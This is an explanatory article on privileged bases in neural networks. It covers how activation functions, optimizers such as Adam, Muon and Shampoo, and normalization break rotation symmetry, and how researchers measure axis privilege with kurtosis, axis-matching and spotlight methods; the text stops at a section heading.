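# Sources of basis privilege in neural networks other than elementwise activation functions

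## What it means for a coordinate to be privileged

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that a neural network's architecture, training objective or training algorithm treats differently from rotated axes. A network stores its intermediate results as lists of numbers called activation vectors. Each entry in a vector is a coordinate, or unit, and the axes corresponding to the entries form the native basis. People who want to find out how a network works often start with single entries and ask, for instance, which inputs make entry 412 large. That question is sensible only if entry 412 differs somehow from the many weighted sums of entries they could study instead.

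The textbook reason for such a difference is the activation function, a nonlinear function that a layer applies to each entry separately. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. But many vectors inside a modern network never pass through an activation function, and optimizers, normalization layers, penalties on the weights and number formats can also make the native axes differ from other directions.

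A rotation is a linear map that preserves all lengths and angles. As a matrix R it satisfies RᵀR = I, so its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. (Reflections satisfy the same equation, and the difference has no bearing on privilege.)

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream through all its layers. The residual stream is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel on shorter vectors. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each token separately by multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying an activation function and multiplying by a second matrix. Normalization layers rescale the vector to a standard size before an attention or MLP layer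 takes it as input.

### A rotation that leaves no trace, and one that does

The simplest network with a hidden layer is linear: f(x) = W₂W₁x, with hidden activation vector h = W₁x. Pick any rotation R, replace W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ. The new network computes

W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is the old output for every input, while its hidden vector is now Rh. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this example to show that a single hidden unit of such a network could represent any feature at all with no change in the output.

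Suppose h is (1, 0) for pictures of cats and (0, 1) for pictures of dogs. The first coordinate looks like a cat detector. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the two vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so the second coordinate is the same for both animals and the first distinguishes them by its sign. Nothing about the network favors either description. The same is true if R is replaced by any invertible matrix A, with A⁻¹ on the other side. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such redundancies, describes this general case.

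With a ReLU between the layers, the network becomes f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), and rotating the hidden values before the ReLU can change the function in a way that no choice of W₂ can undo. For example, if two inputs have hidden values (1, −1) and (0, −2), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 0), which W₂ can send to different outputs. Rotating the hidden values by 45 degrees first moves them to (1.41, 0) and (1.41, −1.41), and the ReLU then turns both into (1.41, 0), so any W₂ gives the two inputs the same output. W₂ can still undo a few changes of basis, such as swapping the two coordinates or tripling one of them, because these have the same effect before the ReLU as after it.

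Brown and colleagues tested whether retraining could recover the accuracy a real classifier loses to a rotation. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each layer in turn, they applied a random rotation to the values entering the activation function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Accuracy fell substantially, and the added error was similar to that from leaving the early layers with random, untrained weights. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues had run a related test with a control in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). They applied either a random rotation or a random shuffle with positive rescaling to one layer, then retrained the later ones. The shuffled networks recovered far better than the rotated ones.

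### Four ingredients of a trained network

Whether an axis can be special depends on more than the activation function. A trained network is the product of the functions that its architecture can express, the loss with any penalties, the random initialization and the optimizer. Write θ for all the weights and Rθ for the weights after a rotation of the hidden layer, which in the example above means (RW₁, W₂Rᵀ). Suppose that four things hold for every rotation R:

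1. The network computes the same function with Rθ as with θ.
2. The loss, penalties included, has the same value at Rθ as at θ.
3. The initialization draws Rθ exactly as often as θ.
4. An optimizer step from Rθ ends at R times the place where a step from θ ends.

If one training run starts at θ₀ and a second at Rθ₀, with the same data in the same order, then by the fourth condition the second run is a rotated copy of the first after every step. By the third condition, the two starting points are equally likely, so the two trained networks are too. A trained network still has some particular basis, but chance alone has picked it, so the native axes should look like axes drawn at random. If they reliably differ from random axes, one of the four conditions has failed. Each source of privilege must therefore break the rotational symmetry of the function class, the loss, the initialization or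 the optimizer.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give this argument step by step for rotations of the input data. They imagine two people fitting the same linear regression by gradient descent, one of whom observes everything in a rotated basis. Both reach the same solution, each in their own basis. The same induction works for a hidden layer, except that the rotation acts on the weights on both sides of the layer instead of on the data. They also list gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian initial weights and a penalty on squared weights as training choices that preserve rotation symmetry. Adam, the optimizer that most language models use, preserves symmetry only under reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) draws the same contrast.

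A small change in parameterization can break rotation symmetry. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) considers a network in which each input weight w is the product of two trainable numbers, w = uv. The network can still express the same functions. But a small gradient step on u and v changes w by roughly (u² + v²) times the step it would take if trained directly, so large weights move faster than small ones. Because this scaling applies to each coordinate separately, training is no longer rotation symmetric.

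The argument is weaker in the other direction, because a broken condition makes privilege possible but doesn't determine how large it is. A break that exists in theory could have no visible effect in any trained network, so only measurement can show how large the effect is.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue that the residual stream's coordinates should be arbitrary, because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a linear map. A large feature pointing in a random direction should then put about 1/√d of its size on each of the d coordinates, or about 3% in their model, where d is 1,280. Yet in large transformers, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times those of any other. After ruling out other candidates, they provisionally attribute this asymmetry to the Adam optimizer.

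### Which changes of basis stay free

A network's symmetry group is the set of changes of basis that its weights can absorb without altering what the network computes. The more of these changes there are, the less a single coordinate can mean. The table is ordered from most freedom to least, and its last column gives the number of continuous parameters for a vector of 768 numbers.

| Changes of basis that stay free | Plain example | Continuous choices, 768 coordinates |
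|---|---|---|
| All invertible maps | Hidden layer of a linear network | 589,824 |
| Rotations | A layer whose only nonlinearity divides a vector by its length | 294,528 |
| Rotations within blocks | 12 attention heads of 64 coordinates each | 24,192 |
| Permutations with positive rescaling | Hidden layer with ReLU | 768 |
| Permutations only | Hidden layer with sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function | 0 |

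The last row still allows many permutations of the coordinates, but neither it nor the row above allows tilting an axis. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the free maps for ReLU are exactly those that carry the positive half-axes onto one another. Swapping or stretching coordinates keeps the set of axes the same, so ReLU and sigmoid privilege the same axes even though ReLU does not fix their scale.

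The block row is an intermediate case. An attention head's matrices can absorb a rotation within its 64 coordinates, but not a rotation that mixes two heads, because each head weights the tokens by its own attention pattern. The architecture therefore privileges each head's subspace, but no particular axis within it.

The groups in the rows do not all nest inside one another. For example, a ReLU layer permits tripling a coordinate, but a rotation-symmetric layer may not, because tripling changes lengths and so is not a rotation.

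Different parts of a transformer have different symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) identifies permutations for the hidden layer of an MLP, invertible maps inside each attention head, and rotations for the residual stream once neighboring matrices have absorbed the learned scale factors of the normalization layers. The paper uses these symmetries to align pairs of independently trained networks, both GPT-2 language models and image transformers. After alignment, averaging two networks' weights raised the loss little or not at all. Earlier attempts with permutations alone had often left a loss barrier between the networks, so this result is decent evidence that the larger symmetry groups hold in trained networks, not only in the equations.

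Inside a head, and in a linear network, any invertible change of coordinates can leave the function unchanged, but training is usually symmetric only under rotations because of how gradients transform. If the loss is the same at Aθ as at θ, the chain rule makes the gradient at Aθ equal to the inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ times the gradient at θ. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proves this lemma in general form. For the optimizer step to transform in the same way as the weights, the gradient would have to be multiplied by A instead. The two are equal exactly when A⁻ᵀ = A, which is the condition for A to be a rotation.

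Even with one hidden unit, rescaling the weights can change how gradient descent trains a network without changing the function it computes. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x, then multiply w₁ by 10 and divide w₂ by 10. The function stays the same, but the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, so it becomes ten times smaller while w₁ becomes ten times larger. Relative to its size, w₁ now changes a hundred times more slowly, and w₂ a hundred times faster. The original and rescaled networks therefore follow different paths in training.

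Gaussian initialization and the usual penalty on squared weights are also unchanged by rotations but not by stretches, because both depend on the weights only through a sum of squares. Newton's method, which uses second derivatives as well as gradients, is one exception. It keeps the symmetry under all invertible maps, though according to Li and colleagues only when the weights start at zero and there is no penalty. Few people train large networks that way. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) separates the symmetries of a loss from the question of which ones the learning rule breaks, and the second question is the one that matters for the coordinates of a trained network.

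### Special treatment, alignment and meaning

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the standard definition of a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A basis is privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special and so potentially encourages features to line up with them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout. Their example of a representation without a privileged basis is a word embedding, the vector that a model assigns to a word, because applying a random invertible map to the embedding and the inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model. They consider a privileged basis the minimum for the question of alignment to make sense, but warn that having one "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned".

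People often conflate three claims: that the architecture or training treats an axis differently, that features align with that axis, and that a person can tell what the axis represents. The first can hold without the second, mainly because of superposition.

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, but this does little harm if the features are rarely active together. For instance, a small model can store five sparse features in two dimensions as the corners of a regular pentagon. The corners are 72 or 144 degrees apart, so at most one of the five directions can lie along an axis, however strongly the architecture favors the axes.

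A privileged basis does not guarantee that each unit represents a single feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in toy models with ten artificial features, five hidden units and a ReLU on the hidden layer. The basis was privileged throughout, and they varied only how often each feature was active. When features were active at least half the time, each unit represented a single feature. At 5 to 8%, the network packed eight features into five units, and every unit responded to several unrelated features. Below about 4%, each feature corresponded to a pair of units, and five units happen to form exactly ten pairs. These results come from the best of a thousand models trained at each setting, so the thresholds should not be assumed to hold in large networks. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) adds the possibility that activations cluster away from the privileged axes.

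Godfrey and colleagues measured readable meaning by counting the units in image classifiers whose activity matched a predefined visual concept. They then rotated the activations and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. The readable units in the standard ResNet-50 therefore depended on the ReLU's special treatment of individual coordinates. A unit can align with a feature without being readable, though, because people may have no concept for that feature.

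A privileged basis can differ between training runs. The order of coordinates is arbitrary, so entry 412 of one network need not match entry 412 of another. Brown and colleagues found that even after the best reordering, networks trained from different random starts were far from sharing one basis, and that making them wider barely helped. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that such networks match better along their native axes than along rotated ones. These findings are compatible because agreement can be better than chance and still poor. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) treats recurrence across systems and interpretable content as independent properties, but tests for both by rotating the activations and checking whether the match with the target gets worse.

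Some methods borrowed from neuroscience give results that depend on the choice of basis. A tuning curve plots one unit's response against some property of the stimulus. A selectivity index summarizes how differently a unit responds to two categories, for example as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are its average responses to each. In the linear network with cats and dogs, the first unit had responses of 1 and 0, which give an index of 1, or perfect selectivity. The 45-degree rotation leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but afterward the second unit has an index of 0, and the first, with responses of 0.71 and −0.71, has an undefined index because its denominator is zero.

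De Varda and colleagues point out that if a layer's coordinates are arbitrary, statistics on single units reveal nothing that statistics on random directions would not. If the coordinates are privileged, the usual measures for comparing networks with one another or with brains would miss any information specific to the axes, because those measures are designed to ignore rotations.

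## How basis privilege is measured

The standard check for basis privilege is a rotation control. Researchers measure something in the native basis, apply the same random rotation to every activation vector, and measure again, much as Godfrey and colleagues did when they counted readable units. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a reliable difference between the two measurements must come from the choice of axes.

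A single random rotation may be unusual, so it is better to draw several. Even with ten, an arbitrary native basis would score higher than all of them one time in eleven. De Varda and colleagues draw ten and repeat the comparison in 12 language models. They also rotate the basis gradually. Any rotation consists of turns within separate planes, and turning each plane through a fraction α of its angle moves the axes from their native positions at α = 0 to random ones at α = 1. If the native axes are privileged, the score should fall as α increases.

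### Kurtosis across one token's coordinates

Elhage and colleagues began by counting outliers with a fixed threshold. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter transformer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. They then wanted a statistic with no threshold to tune, and chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a token whose activation vector has d entries xᵢ with mean m, it is

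per-token kurtosis = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)⁴ / [(1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)²]².

Basis privilege can be measured by computing the kurtosis of each token's activation vector and averaging over many tokens. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Fourth powers grow faster than squares, so a few very large entries raise the kurtosis.

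"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" assumes that without a privileged basis, each feature has a random direction. One can draw a random direction by taking d independent Gaussian numbers and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector, because a Gaussian cloud is equally dense in all directions. The entries of a random direction therefore look like a Gaussian sample, up to a scale factor. An activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Scaling Gaussian numbers and adding independent ones both give Gaussian numbers again, so the entries of the activation vector should also look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. In the transformer the paper studied, the residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3 in the native basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

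A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that it could also arise if the strengths of the features were themselves Gaussian. For example, if each unit in a layer represented exactly one such feature, every unit would have a clear meaning, but the kurtosis would still be 3. They consider Gaussian features unlikely because many features seem to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Values below 3 can also indicate privilege. If every entry is either +1 or −1, the kurtosis is close to 1, and a random rotation raises it to about 3.

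A measurement may also miss privileged axes because it is taken in a different basis. Elhage and colleagues trained one transformer with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that use it. The stream's stored coordinates had a kurtosis of about 3, but heavy tails reappeared when they rotated the same vectors into the basis in which the layers compute.

### Kurtosis of coordinate sizes

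He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use a different kurtosis. They study coordinates that are persistently larger than the rest, because these cause large rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. For each coordinate j, they first compute its root-mean-square size over n inputs,

sⱼ = √[(1/n) Σₐ xₐⱼ²],

where xₐⱼ is the value of coordinate j on input a. Then they take the kurtosis of these sizes across coordinates, without subtracting a mean:

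size kurtosis = (1/d) Σⱼ sⱼ⁴ / [(1/d) Σⱼ sⱼ²]².

Kurtosis across coordinates, computed without centering the activations, equals 1 when all coordinates have the same size and approaches the width d when one coordinate is much larger than the others. Multiplying every activation by the same factor doesn't change it. He et al. report that centering the activations first makes no qualitative difference.

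Size kurtosis is related to the correlations between coordinates. The squared sizes are the diagonal of a d-by-d matrix that holds the average product of each pair of coordinates. A rotation does not change the sum of all squared entries in this matrix, so if it lowers the sum of squares on the diagonal, it must raise the sum of squares off the diagonal. Size kurtosis is therefore highest when the off-diagonal entries are all zero, which happens when the native axes coincide with the principal directions of the activations.

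He and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the max-median ratio. For each input, they divide the largest absolute entry by the median absolute entry, then average over inputs. The ratio is at least 1 and has no upper limit.

Per-token kurtosis and size kurtosis are on different scales, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. For a layer of pure Gaussian noise, per-token kurtosis is 3 and size kurtosis is 1.

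### One large coordinate among a thousand

Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates. On every token, 999 of them are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last one equals 20. The average fourth power is (999 × 3 + 160,000)/1,000, or about 163. The average square is (999 + 400)/1,000, or about 1.4. Per-token kurtosis is then 163/1.4², or about 83. Subtracting the mean changes almost nothing, because the mean is only about 0.02. Size kurtosis is about 82. The max-median ratio is about 30, but it would be about 5 if the large coordinate were Gaussian like the rest.

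All three values are high, even though 999 of the 1,000 axes are arbitrary. Rotating those 999 coordinates among themselves would not change the distribution of the activations. The remaining axis is special, but its coordinate is 20 on every token, so it carries no information about the input.

A random rotation of all 1,000 coordinates spreads the value of 20 across them, so each typically receives about 20/√1,000, or 0.6. Per-token kurtosis drops to about 3. Size kurtosis drops to about 1.2, staying above 1 because some of the new axes point more toward the old large coordinate than others. Size kurtosis after a random rotation lies between 1 and about 3, depending on how much of the activations' total size lies along a few directions. A size kurtosis of 2 could therefore be ordinary in one layer and a sign of privilege in another, and a rotation control is needed to distinguish the two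 cases.

High kurtosis that disappears under rotation proves that at least one axis is privileged, but it does not show how many are or that any unit has a meaning.

The two kurtosis measures can also give completely different results. If each token in the example has one coordinate set to 20, and that coordinate varies across tokens so that each is used equally often, per-token kurtosis is still about 83. But every coordinate now has the same root-mean-square size, so size kurtosis is 1. Size kurtosis therefore fails to detect the arrangement that people who study single units hope to find, in which a large value in one unit singles out particular tokens.

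### Matching axes to a target

To find out whether coordinates carry information, researchers have to compare them with something outside the layer. The usual comparisons of brains with networks ignore rotations, and therefore the tuning of single neurons. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, asked whether that tuning is really arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues applied their axis-matching score to language models. It works as follows:

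1. Record the responses of the layer under study, the source, to a set of stimuli such as sentences. For the same stimuli, record the target, which may be another network's units, small regions of a brain scan, or a linguistic label.
2. On a training portion of the stimuli, match each target unit with the single source unit whose responses correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively. Several target units may share the same source unit.
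3. On stimuli held out from the matching, compute the correlation of each matched pair, flipping the sign if it was negative in training. The score is the average over target units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with randomly rotated source axes, and with the rotation that gives the highest score.

Native axes should score no better than random ones if they are arbitrary, and no rotation can improve on them if they are perfectly aligned with the target. In language models, the native axes scored slightly above random ones and well below the best rotation found. De Varda and colleagues search for that rotation by gradient descent, starting from the native basis, so a better one may exist.

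To see how the three scores relate, suppose the source has two uncorrelated units, a and b, with equal variance, and the target is a copy of a. The native axes score 1. Rotated axes mix a with b, and the better of the two has a correlation of 0.90 with the target, averaged over all angles. If the target is instead a + b, the native score is 0.71, which is worse than the random average, while the best rotation scores 1. With 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance, a target that copies one unit would again give a native score of 1, but the best of the randomly rotated axes would reach only about 0.12. The gap between native and random scores can be much smaller in real networks, partly because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so all rotated axes share much of the same variation.

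The result depends on the target, so the score misses a unit's alignment with any feature that nobody included. The method also requires a careful split of the stimuli into training and held-out sets. In comparisons with brain scans, De Varda and colleagues keep sentences from the same passage on the same side of the split, because neighboring sentences have related content and the scanner's signal changes slowly. Otherwise, a match could look good on held-out sentences only because similar ones were in the training set.

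The result can also depend on whether units are matched on signed or absolute correlation. Khosla and colleagues used signed correlation, so only positive correlations counted. In late layers of GPT-2 XL, all units share one strong direction of variation and have the same sign along it. With signed matching, native units can therefore match only brain regions that vary with the same sign, whereas rotated axes come in both signs and can match either kind of region. Matching on absolute correlation removes this disadvantage for the native basis, which is unrelated to tuning. De Varda and colleagues found that the choice changed only one of their conclusions, the advantage of native axes in one of two brain experiments, which became marginal with signed matching.

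Researchers can also use alignment as a training objective. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes image classifiers trained with an extra loss term that pushes their axes toward or away from those of a reference network. The term uses soft matching, a related measure that compares single units as well as whole populations. Unlike a score computed after training, these experiments can test whether aligned axes help a network do its task.

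### Kurtosis of readout weights

Researchers can also use an outside target to measure how many units a linear readout needs. De Varda and colleagues use ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared weights) to predict a feature from a layer's activations. The feature might be whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word. They then compute the kurtosis of the regression weights across units, using Fisher's definition, which subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. A high value means most of the regression weight is on a few units.

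Ridge regression's squared penalty doesn't change under rotation, so if the activations rotate, the best weights rotate with them and the predictions stay the same. After a random rotation, the weights point in a random direction, and their excess kurtosis should be close to 0 by the same argument as for per-token kurtosis. Any excess kurtosis in the native basis reflects how the feature lies relative to the axes, not how well the regression predicts it.

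This holds only if the units have comparable scales. A unit whose values are 20 times larger needs a weight one-twentieth as large to make the same contribution, so differences in scale alone could give the weights heavy tails. De Varda and colleagues therefore standardize each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 before the fit.

The network's later layers may read the feature differently from the researcher's regression. Ridge regression also tends to divide weight evenly among units that carry the same information, so a feature with many copies across the layer would look spread out even if each copy lay exactly on an axis.

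### Sweeping a direction through planes

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* tests whether activation vectors cluster around the axes of a chosen basis. For each pair of axes, the user rotates a direction through a full circle in the plane they span, starting at the first axis. At each angle, the user calculates the fraction of activation vectors whose cosine similarity with the direction is at least some threshold ε. For ε = 0.9, these are the vectors within about 26 degrees of the direction. The user then plots the fraction against the angle.

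Activations that cluster around the axes produce peaks at multiples of 90 degrees. Peaks halfway between those angles indicate that activations avoid the axes, and a flat curve indicates no preference. Running the same procedure on the basis vectors themselves gives the curve for perfect alignment.

The published tests used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with 10 or 24 units in the compressed layer. These networks applied their activation function along axes rotated away from the native ones. After training, clear oscillations appeared along those rotated axes, but not along random axes and hardly at all along the native axes. The method can therefore distinguish the basis that a network component privileges from the basis in which the computer stores the numbers, if the user already has the right candidate basis to test.

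This method is harder to use in wide layers. A cosine of 0.9 with an axis means that one coordinate accounts for 81% of a vector's squared length. If activations were spread evenly over all directions, a cone with that threshold would contain fewer than one vector in a billion even in 24 dimensions. Some of the autoencoders showed a signal only with thresholds of 0.7 or 0.6. In the 1,000-coordinate example, the vectors have a cosine of only about 0.53 with the large coordinate's axis, so a threshold of 0.9 would detect nothing. At 0.5, nearly all vectors would fall inside the cone whenever it pointed along that axis, but only 999 of the 499,500 planes contain the axis, so the average curve would be almost flat.

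Some peaks come from the geometry of the plot. All planes that share an axis must give the same count when the direction points along that axis, so their curves cross there even in an untrained network. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) also notes that the method discards the lengths of the activation vectors and blurs angles by the width of the cone. Bird's alternative, the Privileged-Plane Projective method, keeps the lengths and avoids the blurring, but the spotlight method is still better suited to statistics on angles.

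*The Spotlight Resonance Method* repeats the sweep on separate categories of images to find out what an axis represents. In an autoencoder trained on small photographs, one axis had strongly negative values for ships and airplanes and positive values for frogs and horses, perhaps because it registers sky and water. Such axes were picked by hand, and the paper describes its readings of them as subjective, so these examples don't show how common readable axes are.

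### Large coordinates and special tokens

The measures differ in what they need and in how easily a few extreme values can distort them.

| Measure | Result if axes are arbitrary | Outside target needed? | Effect of a few large coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis | About 3 | No | Can produce a high value alone |
| Size kurtosis | Between 1 and about 3 | No | Can produce a high value alone |
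| Max-median ratio | Same as after rotation | No | Can produce a high value alone |
| Axis-matching score | Same as after rotation | Yes | Small if units are standardized first |
| Readout-weight kurtosis | About 0 (excess) | Yes | Small if units are standardized first |
| Spotlight Resonance Method | Flat curve | No, but needs a candidate basis | Peaks in a few planes if the cone is wide |

Standardization matters for axis matching even though correlation ignores the scale of each unit. Without it, a random rotation would mix the largest coordinate into every new axis. If that coordinate were unrelated to the target, it would add noise and lower all the rotated scores. The native basis would then look privileged only because it confined the noise to one axis.

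Special tokens cause a separate problem. In most of the models that de Varda and colleagues studied, the first token of a sentence, and sometimes a final punctuation mark, had an activation vector orders of magnitude longer than those of the other tokens, so an average over the sentence would mainly reflect that token. They found that such tokens inflated their results, so they excluded those tokens.

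Size kurtosis has the same weakness, because it squares the values before averaging over inputs. A coordinate that reaches 632 on one token in a thousand and behaves like the other coordinates on the rest has a root-mean-square size of 20, the same as a coordinate that is 20 on every token. Per-token kurtosis distinguishes the two cases, since in the first case it would be near 1,000 on the one token and about 3 on the other 999. That one token would still raise the average over all tokens from 3 to about 4, so it helps to look at the spread across tokens as well as the mean.

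## Adaptive optimizers such as Adam

Adam gives every weight its own step size, which depends on the gradients that weight has had so far. As a result, it can favor the native axes even where the architecture has no preferred axes. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and a running average v of the squared gradient:

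m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

after a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. The learning rate η sets the overall size of the steps, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. AdamW, the usual version for language models, takes the same step and also shrinks the weights slightly.

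### The same gradient in two bases

On the first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so their ratio is almost exactly +1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by about η, regardless of its gradient's size.

If two weights have the gradient (1, 0.1), Adam's first step is (1, 1), ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees before the step changes the gradient to (0.64, 0.78), but the step is still (1, 1). Rotated back, that step is (1.41, 0). The two steps have the same length but point 45 degrees apart. Plain gradient descent would move along (1, 0.1) in both cases.

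Adam's steps depend on the basis because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after it. This affects the residual stream because each matrix that writes to the stream has one row of weights per stream coordinate. Rotating the stream mixes those rows, and Adam's step for the mixed rows differs from what you get by mixing its steps for the original rows.

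### Optimizers that rotate with the weights

Unlike Adam, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of data, does not privilege a basis. With momentum, its step is a weighted sum of past gradients, so rotating all the gradients rotates the step in the same way.

An optimizer can use adaptive step sizes without privileging a basis. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) describes a version of Adam that divides all entries of the update by the same number, computed from the average squared gradient. Rotations don't change that average, so this version is rotation-equivariant. Singh also proves that an update is never rotation-equivariant if it applies the same fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry.

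Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, treats the momentum as a whole matrix M. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, which for a matrix with independent columns gives the step

M(MᵀM)^(−1/2).

If the residual stream rotates by R, a matrix that writes to it has momentum RM instead of M. MᵀM stays the same, because (RM)ᵀRM = MᵀRᵀRM = MᵀM. The new step, RM(MᵀM)^(−1/2), is therefore R times the old one, as equivariance requires. For a matrix with the single column (1, 0.1), Muon's step is about (0.995, 0.0995), which has the same direction as the gradient. In practice, Muon approximates this formula with a few matrix multiplications, and Singh notes that the approximation is also exactly equivariant.

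Shampoo accumulates two matrices from the gradients G of a weight matrix, A = ΣGGᵀ and B = ΣGᵀG, and takes the step A^(−1/4) G B^(−1/4). When a rotation R is applied to the residual stream, G becomes RG, A becomes RARᵀ and B stays the same. The new step is RA^(−1/4)RᵀRGB^(−1/4), which equals R times the old step because RᵀR = I. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* works through the same calculation for rotated input data.

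SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam. It rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices, runs AdamW there and rotates the result back. It still has one step size per coordinate, but the coordinates are derived from the gradients and rotate with them. The order and signs of the eigenvectors are arbitrary, but they don't affect the final update. SOAP therefore depends far less on the stored basis than AdamW does, although its updates are fully independent of that basis only if the eigenvectors are up to date and neither matrix has repeated eigenvalues.

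Singh tested the consequences by fitting a product of two factors to recover a known 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. The model's output doesn't change if both factors rotate together. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and the shared-step version of Adam all came closer to the true matrix than Adam and four other optimizers with per-coordinate nonlinearities, although the worst run in the first group had an error of 0.313 and the best in the second had 0.337. Moving Adam gradually from separate step sizes to a shared one lowered its error from 0.570 to 0.201. Another variant was equivariant but kept unequal step sizes. It closed only about 30% of the gap, so most of Adam's disadvantage on this problem came from something other than its dependence on the axes.

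Singh compared pairs of transformers that initially compute the same function but have different rotations inside their attention heads. Gradient descent kept the two models in each pair together. Adam separated them at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as a tiny random change to the weights did. Adam's dependence on the basis therefore affects a transformer's weights, but it could still leave the native axes looking no different from random ones. Researchers have tested this most directly in the residual stream.

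### Ruling out causes other than Adam

Elhage and colleagues first considered normalization as a possible cause of the outliers they counted in their transformer. Standard LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and both operations depend on the axes. The researchers trained a model that skipped the subtraction and used a single gain for all coordinates, which made normalization the same in any rotated basis. This model performed as well as the original, but its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm's dependence on the axes was not necessary for the outliers.

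Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues took the trained model with the modified normalization and rotated its residual stream, changing the weights to match so that the output would stay the same in exact arithmetic. The loss was about 3.02, and the rotation raised it only slightly, by less than the difference between two random initializations, so the trained model evidently did not depend on having its large values on particular coordinates.

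Precision could still have mattered during training, when gradients also span many orders of magnitude. The group therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original model, and neither had heavy tails in the stream's stored coordinates.

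In the shared-rotation model described earlier, heavy tails reappeared in the basis in which the layers compute. This is strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, because the additions that could lose digits take place in the stream. With independent rotations, the tails just before the MLP layers were small and mostly in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer has only a small effect, and that large outliers arise when all the layers work in the same basis.

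Both results are consistent with Adam causing the basis privilege. In the shared-rotation model, the weights are expressed in the basis used for computation, and Adam calculates its averages in that same basis. With independent rotations, Adam still favors certain axes in each layer, but these correspond to different directions in the residual stream, so the effects don't accumulate across layers.

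Elhage and colleagues' conclusion about Adam remained provisional because they had not trained a model with any other optimizer, and they acknowledged that a further mechanism might exist.

In other experiments, transformers did train worse when Adam worked in a rotated basis. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam did significantly worse at training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 when all the model's weights were first mixed through repeated shuffles and small rotations. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating one type of transformer layer at a time usually did little harm, except for the attention value matrices and the embeddings. Rotations hardly affected the image classifier ResNet-50. These rotations act directly on the weights and can mix them in ways that no change of basis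 in the residual stream would. Adam may therefore benefit from some structure in the stored weights even though it can do without the stream's axes.

### Training with SGD instead

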